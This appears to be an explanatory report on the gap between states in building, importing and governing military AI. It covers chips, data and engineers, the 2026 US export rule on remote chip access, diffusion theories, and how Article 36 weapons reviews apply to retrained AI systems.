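# Trust and the Capacity Gap in Military AI

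## What the capacity gap is and who stands on each side

The capacity gap is the difference between states in their ability to build, test, operate and govern military AI. Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces, or others acting on their behalf, use for tasks ranging from ordering spare parts to choosing targets. A small number of states build such systems. Most others buy them, face adversaries that have them, or do without them, and many of these governments lack the engineers to test a system and the officials to write rules for it.

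Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, described the capacity gap from the weaker side at an international summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. He argued that the gap in surveillance, cyber warfare and autonomous systems put Malaysia and other countries of the global South at a disadvantage and could lead to "monopolies, exploitation and unfair practices", according to The Sun Malaysia's *AI capability gap in defence sector affects Malaysia, developing nations* (2024). He gave credit to Malaysia's national AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025 but pointed to technological limits and a shortage of skilled people. His speech is good evidence of how a government in that position sees the gap, but it does not establish that monopolies or exploitation have followed.

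### What counts as military AI

States have no agreed definition of AI. The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology* (2025) describes it broadly as systems that learn, predict, decide and perform tasks that people think need something like human intelligence. Armed forces use these systems in very different ways, as three examples show.

Predictive maintenance tools are logistics software that estimates when a part of a vehicle or aircraft will fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand and depots can stock what they will need. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that armed forces often adapt these tools from civilian transport and inventory software.

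A decision-support system analyses information and suggests options or targets to a human commander. The best-known is the Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces used it to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026.

An autonomous weapon, as usually described, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). A loitering munition, a one-way attack drone that circles until it strikes, is remote-controlled if a pilot steers it onto the target by radio and autonomous if its software picks the target after launch. The two kinds may look exactly the same. Activists report that autonomous drones have already struck in a few conflict zones, though no armed force has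 fielded them widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

States also disagree about what counts as "military". Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, summarises five regional consultations that governments held in 2025 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Some Latin American and Caribbean participants pointed out that their region has no wars between states, so their armed forces mostly do other things, such as building airports. Others asked whether a ministry's cloud storage or AI office software belongs in the discussion. Persi Paoli and colleagues answer with a map of operations that runs from armed conflict, through counter-piracy and border security, to disaster relief, and they do not see this variety as an obstacle to common rules. That may be right for diplomacy, but it makes the gap harder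 to measure, because on the widest reading a ministry that runs AI office software on a foreign cloud already uses military AI.

### The forums

Governments argue about these systems mainly in three forums. One is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments, companies and researchers meet to agree on voluntary principles. The summits were held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, where fewer states endorsed the outcome than before. The next is in Nairobi in April 2027.

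The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security, and every UN member has a seat and a vote on it. The committee drafts resolutions for the full Assembly to adopt. These include the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, adopted in December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The treaty's expert group deals only with lethal autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on two more years to develop an instrument without settling whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

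### Technical capacity and policy capacity

Technical capacity is the computing power, data, engineers, money and test facilities that a state needs to build or check a system. Checking matters as much as building because a buyer cannot simply rely on the seller's test results. Persi Paoli and colleagues note, for example, that a system that meets its standard in a desert may not do as well in snow.

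Policy capacity consists of the officials, lawyers, strategies and procedures that a state needs to decide how it may use a system and to negotiate rules for it. It often does not come with technical capacity, though people tend to assume that it does.

Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, but in 2023 it joined Panama, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and ten others in submitting a complete draft protocol on autonomous weapons to the CCW. In 2025 it and Spain led the General Assembly's talks on a scientific panel for civilian AI. Drafting treaty text requires lawyers and diplomats, but not a computing cluster. Kenya is a similar case. It has a national AI strategy and co-hosted the African consultation in 2025. It will also host the first REAIM summit in Africa, on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026). Yet Africa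 is "largely absent from the development of these technologies", according to TechCabal's *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* (2026).

The opposite case, systems without a policy, is also common. The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found documented military AI activity in 73 countries, 19 of which had no official strategy or policy. The true number without a policy is probably higher, since the tracker counts any official document or institution that signals defence-related AI activity, including a general national strategy with security implications. But its definition of activity is also loose, which may inflate the count. A country qualifies if an AI developer's model is "credibly positioned for use" by its forces or its defence contractors, which does not require a working system.

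Having a policy is also a matter of degree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, compared defence AI policies in 45 countries. MacKenzie reports in *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* that much of what exists is guidance or political signalling that no purchase or deployment depends on. Adoption trails in the global South, but the same comparison shows the United States lagging on ethical frameworks, and a shortage of lawyers is not a plausible explanation for that.

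The number of states that reply to UN requests for their views is a rougher measure of policy capacity. In 2025 the Secretary-General invited every member state to give its views on military AI outside autonomous weapons, and 31 states replied in time for his report. The year before, 73 had replied on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that states are better able to address autonomous weapons, or at least have more developed positions on them, which is plausible after a decade of talks. Egypt is the only African state on the list of replies in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), and Malaysia is missing from the list, seven months after its minister's speech in Seoul.

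Türkiye and the United States are also missing from the UN table, so a state's silence may not mean it lacks capacity. The United States also stayed away from the first UN meeting on military AI, in Geneva in June 2026. That autumn it told the First Committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. A state can be missing because its small foreign ministry has only one disarmament officer, or because it is a great power that prefers no rules.

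### Producers, importers and states with neither

A producer state's own firms or armed forces build the military AI it uses. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are the clearest examples. A non-producer state does not build significant military AI itself. Non-producers that buy, license or receive it from abroad are importing states, and the rest have neither the systems nor the industry to build them.

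Afina reports that officials from most states in the 2025 consultations saw their countries and regions as purchasers of foreign technology. Afina gives no count, but the view came up in all regions. General-purpose AI models have made importing easier. The Belfer Center at Harvard argues that building a national model costs too much for smaller states, while models that others have built lower the barrier to military use. A state with no military AI can therefore become an importer fairly quickly, with a licence and some integration work, without getting any closer to producing its own.

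States without military AI can still be exposed to it. According to TechCabal, Africa accounted for over 40 per cent of the world's armed conflicts in 2025. African governments in the consultations worried most about AI reaching armed groups, which can modify commercial drones without following the procurement rules that bind an army.

Many states belong to more than one of these groups. One may build its own drones, license a language model from an American company and buy its air-defence software from a third country. A state's group depends on the system in question, and the labels describe what the state mostly relies on.

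### Why "North and South" fits badly

Mohamed Khaled, like most speakers on the subject, placed the gap between developed and developing countries. This fits the extremes, since the few states that can build everything are mostly rich and those with neither systems nor policies are mostly poor. But "developing country" is an economic category, and it predicts rather little about the capacity of states in between.

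Ukraine is one of the poorest countries in Europe, but German Marshall Fund (2026) places it beside the United States and Israel as a state that uses AI across its military operations, including targeting, while America's richer European allies have been more restrained. Much of this is due to war. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so forces move more of the decision-making onto the drone itself. Türkiye, which is poorer than most of its NATO allies, builds and exports armed drones.

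India and Pakistan are both developing countries with nuclear weapons, but they have taken quite different positions on autonomous weapons. In the CCW, India, Japan and Singapore have argued that a weapon should count as autonomous only if it can identify, select and engage a target. Most other states consider identification part of selection and want a definition that covers more weapons. India and Israel also had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most parties accept. Bruun and colleagues attribute the dispute over definitions to states' vested interests in how much a future instrument covers. They do not attribute a particular motive to India, but its position is what one would expect from a state that intends to own such weapons.

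Pakistan, by contrast, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Its 2025 submission to the Secretary-General divides the work among four UN forums, with nuclear risks going to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, and humanitarian questions to the CCW. In 2023, before it had a national AI policy, Pakistan proposed a new agenda item on military AI at the Conference. Its first policy was only months old when its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, addressed a debate on AI in New York, according to The Standard's *Pakistan Warns A.I. Can Make Future Wars More Dangerous*.

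Singapore is the opposite kind of exception to this scheme. It is among the richest countries per head, yet it belongs to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. It has its own defence technology agency but buys many of its major weapons abroad. It also helped to organise the Seoul summit, where the minister from a neighbouring country spoke of being left behind.

### The trust deficit

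Unequal capacity would matter less if states trusted one another to keep their word. A trust deficit exists when a state has too little confidence in another's word for the two to cooperate. Afina notes a reported trust deficit in South Asia, where participants feared that AI could speed up a conventional clash until it turned nuclear. They therefore saw a need for confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as notification or information exchange, that reduce fear and misreading between states.

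Distrust of a machine is a separate problem. An officer who cannot see why a program recommended a target has reason to doubt it, and the usual remedy is testing and documentation. The states that replied to the Secretary-General were also concerned about "excessive trust by humans in AI applications." In its submission, Pakistan warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is flawed or incomplete.

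Importing states have to ask whether they can trust a supplier, or the government behind it, to keep the system running, admit to faults and leave their data alone. Arguello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, calls the danger "importing dependency". Participants in the 2025 consultations also said that foreign systems may not suit local conditions and values.

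Speakers at these meetings often use the word "trust" for all of this, but a remedy for one kind of distrust does not fix the others. A good field trial may settle an officer's doubts about a targeting program, but it gives a neighboring state no reason to believe promises about when the program will be used, and may well alarm that state. A buyer can be satisfied with both the program and the vendor and still worry about the next election in the vendor's country.

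## Why only some states can build military AI

To build military AI, a state needs the same main inputs as any AI company. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists these as computing power, data and engineering talent, and says all three are concentrated in a handful of firms in a handful of countries. An armed force also needs data from military operations, a large budget and the ability to reorganise itself around software.

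Costa Rica and Spain helped set up the panel, a civilian body whose 40 scientists serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly barred them from studying military uses of AI, so their figures describe the civilian industry. The figures are still useful here because armed forces now use the same chips, models and engineers, but the figures do not cover whatever a state has built in secret.

### Chips and data centres

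Engineers train a large model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. In 2025 the United States hosted 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent, according to the UN panel. These shares are based on where clusters are located, not who owns them. A data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company, so governments outside the two leaders probably control less than 10 per cent of this computing power. China's share may be too low, because the count covers only known clusters and armed forces have reasons to hide theirs.

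The supply chain for advanced chips explains much of why only some states can build military AI. At several steps, a single company has 80 per cent or more of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the chips used for AI. A state that wanted its own supply would have to match all of these companies. Even the United States has not done that, but its firms control enough of the supply chain that the US government can deny chips to other states.

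A chip shortage matters most for large general-purpose models, which need large amounts of computing power to train and much more to serve thousands of analysts at once. It matters less for small systems, such as software that recognises vehicles in a video feed, which can be trained on a modest cluster and run on a cheap processor inside a drone.

### Models and engineers

American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which the UN panel cited. The United States and China together produced nearly nine in ten. One reason is the cost of computing power. Another is that developers increasingly use the best existing models to build new ones, which helps the leaders stay ahead.

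Engineers go where they can find chips and high pay. Private companies made 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, so most people who know how to train such models work for companies rather than ministries. Defence ministries can rarely match what companies pay, and they often need citizens who can pass a security check, which rules out many candidates. The panel notes that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand changes in AI. Rich states can hire contractors to make up for this, but poor states may train good engineers at their universities and then lose them to countries that have the chips.

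### Military data

A model can learn very little from public text and images about what a tank under a camouflage net looks like from a drone at dusk, or how a radio link behaves under jamming. Data of this kind comes from armed forces that fly many sensors, hold frequent exercises or fight. The states that have it usually classify it, so it does not spread online as civilian training data does.

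War produces large amounts of such data. A Ukrainian system called OCHI had stored two million hours of drone video from the front by December 2024, its developer told Reuters, and fighting added five or six terabytes a day. Wealth helps less with getting this data than with any other input, and Ukraine's supply of it helps explain the country's wide use of AI. But the data goes out of date within months as each side changes its camouflage, tactics and jamming, and video from Ukrainian fields is a poor guide to conditions in a jungle or a strait.

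### Money

Military spending is almost as concentrated as computing power. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (2025) that the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India accounted for 60 per cent of the world total, and the United States alone for 37 per cent. Israel is not among the top five, but it clearly builds its own military AI and is more advanced in it than Germany and India, which spend far more. Money probably matters mainly because the other inputs depend on it. It pays for test ranges and for projects that fail, and a ministry that spends most of its budget on salaries and pensions has little left for either.

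### Armed forces that can reorganise

An army can use a new truck much as it used the old one, but to use targeting software it has to share data that its units used to keep to themselves, update the software every few weeks and decide which officer may act on the software's suggestions. It often also has to change how it buys equipment, because a ten-year procurement cycle is too slow for software.

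The United States has more of every other input to military AI than any other state, but its armed forces still find the technology hard to adopt. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses autonomous drones as its case study. It draws on the author's service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces and industry. According to the paper, AI already plays a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis but will spread more slowly in machines that move through the physical world. The Pentagon's Replicator programme is consistent with that. It set out in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 but had received hundreds by then.

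Interviews in one large bureaucracy do not show how well a small army could build military AI. A force of 10,000 has fewer commands to persuade and less old equipment to protect, so it might change faster if it had the engineers. War seems to speed up reorganisation more than funding does.

### How chip export controls work

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has widened the restrictions several times. The newest and broadest step is the US Commerce Department rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), in force since 19 November 2026.

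The controls work through licences. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that before November, exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to ship to a customer anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. US law covers foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, even if they never enter the United States. The controls would be nearly useless without this rule, because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

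Until November, Chinese companies could apparently still rent computing time on American AI chips they were barred from buying. A 2023 rule barred chips meant "for an entity" based in China but did not plainly cover a data centre in another country that sold computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now holds that the 2023 rule always covered such rentals.

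Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that rents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

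The rule counts data centres that share work over a network together, so splitting a customer's work between buildings does not avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a centre that takes on Chinese customers only after the chips have arrived. Centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users.

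Anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because the US government considers the risk of diversion to China higher there. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. The rule that introduced this requirement also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted all countries into tiers of access but which no administration ever enforced. Export controls on some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, ended with it.

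### China's complaint and the American case

China objected within a day. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", which means applying a country's law to people and companies outside its territory (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

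The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that a rival with large amounts of computing power could train and run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or that support cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House committee on China, said that the rule closes loopholes China had exploited for years.

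Both sides have a point. "Long-arm" is a fair description of a rule under which a data centre in Thailand, which has no part in the dispute, may need an American licence to serve a Chinese client. Yet the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a system that plans strikes, and an exporter cannot tell which. The rule therefore classifies customers mainly by headquarters and volume, so it covers many Chinese companies that do no military work. The American argument is based on what the chips could do, not on a particular weapon built with rented chips.

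Security may not be the only motive for the rule. It appeared shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* said it could give Washington new leverage. After the meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the curbs among the things that could strain the US-China truce.

### Whether the controls widen the gap

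The controls are meant to preserve the gap in computing power between the United States and China. It is hard to tell how much of the present gap they explain, because American companies would have outspent most others anyway. China still produced 35 notable models in 2025, after three years of restrictions, so the controls have not kept it out of the small group of states that can build large models.

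The rule affects non-producers differently. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser, told CNA that it most affects data-centre operators with Chinese customers, but also anyone who wants to own chips, including telecoms companies, research institutes and state-backed AI projects. Customers who rent from an American cloud company are less affected. The rule therefore makes it easier for a government in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta to depend on an American provider, and slower to become independent of one. This gives some concrete support to the complaint about monopolies that Malaysia's defence minister had made two years earlier, although the cause is a rivalry between two other countries.

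Enforcing chip controls also requires policy capacity. Washington says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. A state therefore needs customs officers and investigators who can trace servers through chains of resellers, or it risks losing access to chips. Experts also told CNA that the region could use the episode to strengthen its oversight and become more attractive to investors. Singapore is better placed to do that than Indonesia.

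The rule also affects some producers. Chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for the easier "authorized" status and will face immediate disruption unless they already hold another approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The firm adds that the rule requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved entities.

The rule is only weeks old, and officials will review case by case any application for a data centre that serves Chinese customers. If they approve most applications quickly, non-producers will face little more than paperwork. But Hendrichs expects months of delay for new projects with Chinese links, and lenders will not finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive.

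### What the UN panel said about relying on others

The UN panel says a country can have access to AI without having closed the gap. Countries that rely on foreign models, cloud infrastructure and data pipelines may gain AI but lose practical control over its standards, safeguards and fit with local conditions. The panel says most member states depend on "systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". It adds that a supplier of computing power can coerce a customer by threatening to cut it off.

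In mid-2026 the US government restricted foreign access to some advanced American models. It soon lifted the restrictions, but they had already prompted calls in India to speed up work on the country's own models.

The panel suggests that countries pool money, data and computing power, since few can afford to build military AI alone. It also thinks open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could help somewhat. Users can keep sensitive data on their own systems, and the developer cannot cut off their access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither see nor prevent this.

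None of these findings concerns armed forces, because the mandate excludes them, but they probably apply to armed forces at least as strongly. Losing a foreign model for a week would be a serious problem for a hospital, but armed forces also have adversaries who may try to cause such a loss. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) describes sovereignty over AI as a spectrum of strategies, not something a country has or lacks. This description suits defence ministries well, because few can hope to own everything they use, but most can choose which dependence to avoid first.

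### Who adopts and who can copy

Political scientists have long debated why some military innovations spread and others stay with a few states. If states can't build military AI because they lack money, the gap may close as prices fall, but it may not if they lack accumulated skill.

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that a state adopting a military innovation needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. How an innovation spreads depends on how much of each it requires. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both, and only a few navies ever mastered them. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing but required established armed groups to change how they worked, so newer groups took it up while older ones such as the Provisional IRA did not. Andrea and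 Mauro Gilli disputed this explanation of suicide bombing in 2014 and pointed to tactical incentives instead.

Horowitz has since applied the idea to AI, which he compares to the combustion engine or electricity rather than a single weapon. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) describes two possible outcomes. If companies drive the technology, military uses could spread quickly and early adopters would gain little. If military uses prove harder to derive from commercial AI than people expect, China and the United States would keep a larger lead. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leans towards the first outcome for most applications. He adds that effective military use may demand more organisational change than established armed forces will accept.

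Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, Chinese hackers could reach the plans of American stealth aircraft, but China still struggled to match the aircraft. Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Washington Post that military technologies "are not plug-and-play", because a country needs an advanced industrial and scientific base to use stolen secrets.

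The Gillis' main modern case, China, is now dated. China flew two new tailless combat aircraft in public view in December 2024, and whatever their real performance, a country that can build them is still advancing. The Gillis' explanation may still be right, because China made this progress by building up the industrial base they considered necessary. Few other countries could do the same.

The history of electricity also weakens the more hopeful reading of Horowitz. *Engines of power* compares AI with military electrification and notes that Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. Russia nevertheless failed to exploit electrification fully because its electrical industry was weak, while Britain led because its industry was stronger. Although electricity was a general-purpose technology, the advantage still went to countries with engineers and factories. The parallel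 is imperfect, since a country today can download an AI model in an afternoon, while power stations had to be built.

The gap is closing by itself in some layers of military AI but not in others. Small drones are cheap, good models are free to download, and commercial software does much of what only a defence laboratory could do 20 years ago. Many people cite these changes to argue, contrary to both theories, that the gap as a whole is closing by itself.

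### Models

The gap between states in using AI models is narrowing quickly. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leading proprietary ones by months. A defence ministry with a few good engineers can download one, adapt it to its own language and documents, and run it on a server that no foreign company can switch off. Such a model is often good enough for translation, summarising reports or sorting intercepted messages. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. A ministry that worries about being cut off already has reason to prefer the Chinese models.

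The gap in building models is not narrowing in the same way. Someone who has the weights can adapt a model but cannot reproduce it, because developers usually keep the training data and methods private. The supply of new weights also depends on a few companies that can stop releasing them. Alibaba's Qwen models helped create the Chinese open-weight ecosystem, but in November 2026 the company launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported. A state that relies on open weights can keep using the models it has, but it has no guarantee of getting newer ones.

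### Drones

Cheap drones are the strongest evidence for the claim. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025 for some 2.6 billion dollars, or less than 600 dollars each. A pilot steers these small aircraft through a camera feed. Both of Horowitz's costs are low for these drones, since a workshop can assemble one and a soldier can learn to fly it in weeks. His theory correctly predicts that such weapons spread to poor states and armed groups.

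The drones that have spread, though, are mostly remote-controlled. A drone that finds its own target under jamming needs software trained on good military data, and tests to show that it does not attack the wrong vehicle. Such software is easier to copy than a jet engine, so the gap may narrow here as well, but more slowly and with less reliable results. Production also depends on Chinese factories for many of the motors, batteries and cameras, so even a country that assembles a million drones a year can run short of parts.

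Larger drones are a middle case. Türkiye's exports show that a state outside the richest group can become a producer of one class of weapon. Türkiye already had a substantial aerospace industry, as the Gillis would expect, and most importing states lack one.

### Integrated targeting networks

A targeting network combines data from satellites, aircraft, drones, radars and intercepted signals into one picture. It proposes targets, passes them to a unit that can strike, and records the result. The Maven Smart System is the software part of such a network. None of its pieces is secret in principle, and a good commercial team could build a convincing imitation of the interface. The hard part is connecting the software to hundreds of sensors and weapons from different decades, and then persuading rival services to share their data.

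Under both theories, few states should be able to build the network, because it is expensive, requires deep reorganisation and consists mostly of the systems integration that the Gillis consider hardest to copy. NATO, whose European members include some of the world's richest states, bought a version of Maven from the American company Palantir in 2025 instead of building its own. If those states found it easier to buy, a state with a tenth of their engineers is unlikely to build one soon.

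Ukraine is the best counterexample. Its engineers, many of them volunteers at first, built a battlefield-management system called Delta that combines reports from drones, sensors and troops. So a fairly poor country can write the software and reorganise around it when the alternative is defeat. But Ukraine also relies on satellite links and intelligence that it does not own, and these are the most expensive parts of a network.

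Commercial software helps importers at this layer, because a government can now buy in a year what it could not have built in ten. This narrows the gap in what armed forces can do on a given day, but not the gap in the ability to build such networks. That second gap may even grow, since the seller keeps improving the product while the buyer learns to use it.

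## Why many states lack a policy on military AI

A government that buys a targeting program still has to decide who may use it, for what purposes, and who is responsible for its use. Many governments have not made these decisions. No treaty lists what a national policy on military AI must contain, but officials at the 2024 and 2025 consultations repeatedly named much the same parts: a ministry in charge, a strategy, procurement rules, weapons reviews, training for operators and a position for international talks.

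### What a working policy consists of

Suppose a company offers a mid-sized army a decision-support system that ranks possible targets. The defence ministry will want to decide, but the foreign ministry negotiates about such systems abroad, and the police or the intelligence service may want the same program. Afina reports that some states said in the 2025 consultations that they had set up inter-ministerial committees for such decisions, and that some had named one office to coordinate training and other capacity-building.

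A strategy records what the armed forces want AI for and what they will not use it for. Officials said that a dedicated strategy would also let them identify what they lack and budget for it. A ministry without one is more likely to buy whatever suppliers offer.

Procurement rules set out what a seller must hand over before and after the sale. UNIDIR tested officials' priorities in an exercise at each of the 2025 consultations. In a fictional escalating conflict, participants had two months to buy an electronic-warfare system, a swarm of surveillance drones and an upgrade to a decision-support system. For each purchase, they picked three of ten possible contract terms. For the decision-support system, participants in all regions voted heavily for regular legal reviews, access to training and test data, and a duty on the supplier to keep the system reliable. For the electronic-warfare system,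 they cared more about maintenance. The participants were invited and did not speak for their governments, but the results suggest that one standard contract would serve a ministry badly.

Commanders need training as well as operators, and so do the officials who buy and evaluate systems. States at the 2024 consultations wanted this, according to Afina in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*. If a screen shows a "success rate" of 90 per cent beside a proposed strike, for example, the officer needs to know what counts as a success and which data the figure comes from.

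A negotiating position sets out which limits the state could accept. It is easier to write once the other parts of the policy exist, because a diplomat who does not know what the army uses cannot say what it could give up. Some governments gave their lack of a national position as a reason for not endorsing the REAIM texts.

### How a weapons review works

A weapons review is the most technical part of a policy and the only one that a treaty requires. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty covers acquiring weapons as well as developing them, so it also applies to states that import them.

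During the drafting of Article 36, some states proposed an international body to judge new weapons, but the idea got little support, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law centre at the US military academy at West Point. Each state therefore judges its own weapons. It can use a standing committee or a single official, according to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), so in principle a small ministry can comply without a new department.

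The reviewers would first decide whether they have to review the target-ranking program at all. It doesn't fire anything, so it is hardly a weapon. Buchan counts equipment as a "means of warfare" if it directly affects a force's ability to attack. He therefore includes Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to mark suspected members of armed groups as possible targets, even though people made the final decisions. He excludes software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general, so the same program might need a review in one country but not in another.

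The reviewers then collect evidence of how the program behaves, including its training, test results and intended purpose. Lawyers need engineers' help to understand this material. Tests on a range are a fair guide to a rifle's accuracy elsewhere, but an AI system is harder to judge this way. Its training data may leave out the country where the army will use it. An enemy may alter a school bus's appearance so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. The program may also distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in tests for reasons its developers cannot explain, in which case, Buchan writes, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement".

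Reviewers must then compare the expected use with the law. They have traditionally looked at bans on particular weapons and at the general ban on weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. For a program that helps choose targets, they must also consider the rules for each attack: whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and what precautions the attackers must take. If the police will also use the program, reviewers must consider human rights law too.

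A review can end in a ban, a clearance or a clearance with conditions. Conditions matter most for AI because whether a system is lawful often depends on where and how people use it. Buchan's examples are limiting a system to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to constant direct human control. If the conditions are technically impossible or would not make the use lawful, the state cannot lawfully field the system. Even if the review finds the use lawful, the ministry can refuse to buy the system because of cost or policy. The officers who use the system also have to know the conditions, so a review achieves little if the army does not train them.

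### What changes when the system is retrained

Six months after the sale, the supplier might retrain the program because the enemy has changed its camouflage. The screen and the purpose would stay the same, but the model would be different. The army would then have to decide whether the program counts as "new" again.

Buchan argues that a state must repeat its Article 36 review after a material change. Software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to attack the enemy's networks, but making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient does not require one. Britain's defence ministry went further in 2016 and promised another review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, including in service, which Buchan considers more than Article 36 requires.

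Retraining falls between Buchan's two examples. The program does the same job as before, but it may make different mistakes. For example, a model that has learned the new camouflage may have become worse at recognising an ambulance. Whether that change is material depends on the error rates, which the army can learn only by testing again. So even under Buchan's narrower rule, the army has to do much of a review before it knows whether it needs one.

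The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* suggests that US Army headquarters could review the basic system and leave modifications to legal staff in the theatre of operations. It also argues that the Army should define when retraining on an enemy's new tactics becomes a substantial modification. This is sensible advice for an army with many lawyers, but a force with only one officer who understands the subject cannot divide the work this way.

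Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, look for a firmer legal basis for repeat reviews in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. That article is not limited to new weapons or to the time before an army fields them, and it also binds states that never joined the Protocol. Buchan agrees that it requires a review before a weapon enters service but finds the duty narrower than Article 36, because it covers only humanitarian law while Article 36 also covers other international law.

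Importing states also have a practical problem, because the supplier usually does the retraining. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies increasingly deliver military AI as a service, update it over time, and may hold back test data as trade secrets. The state still has the legal duty to review the system but may lack the means to do so. Unless the contract requires the company to announce each retraining and supply new test results, the state may not know there is anything to review.

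### How many states review weapons

Fewer than 20 states are known to review new weapons, although more than 170 are party to the Protocol. The count of fewer than 20 comes from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 Australian article in The Strategist, which found only Australia and New Zealand on record as conducting reviews in the Asia-Pacific region. Buchan cited the count in 2026 without making a new one.

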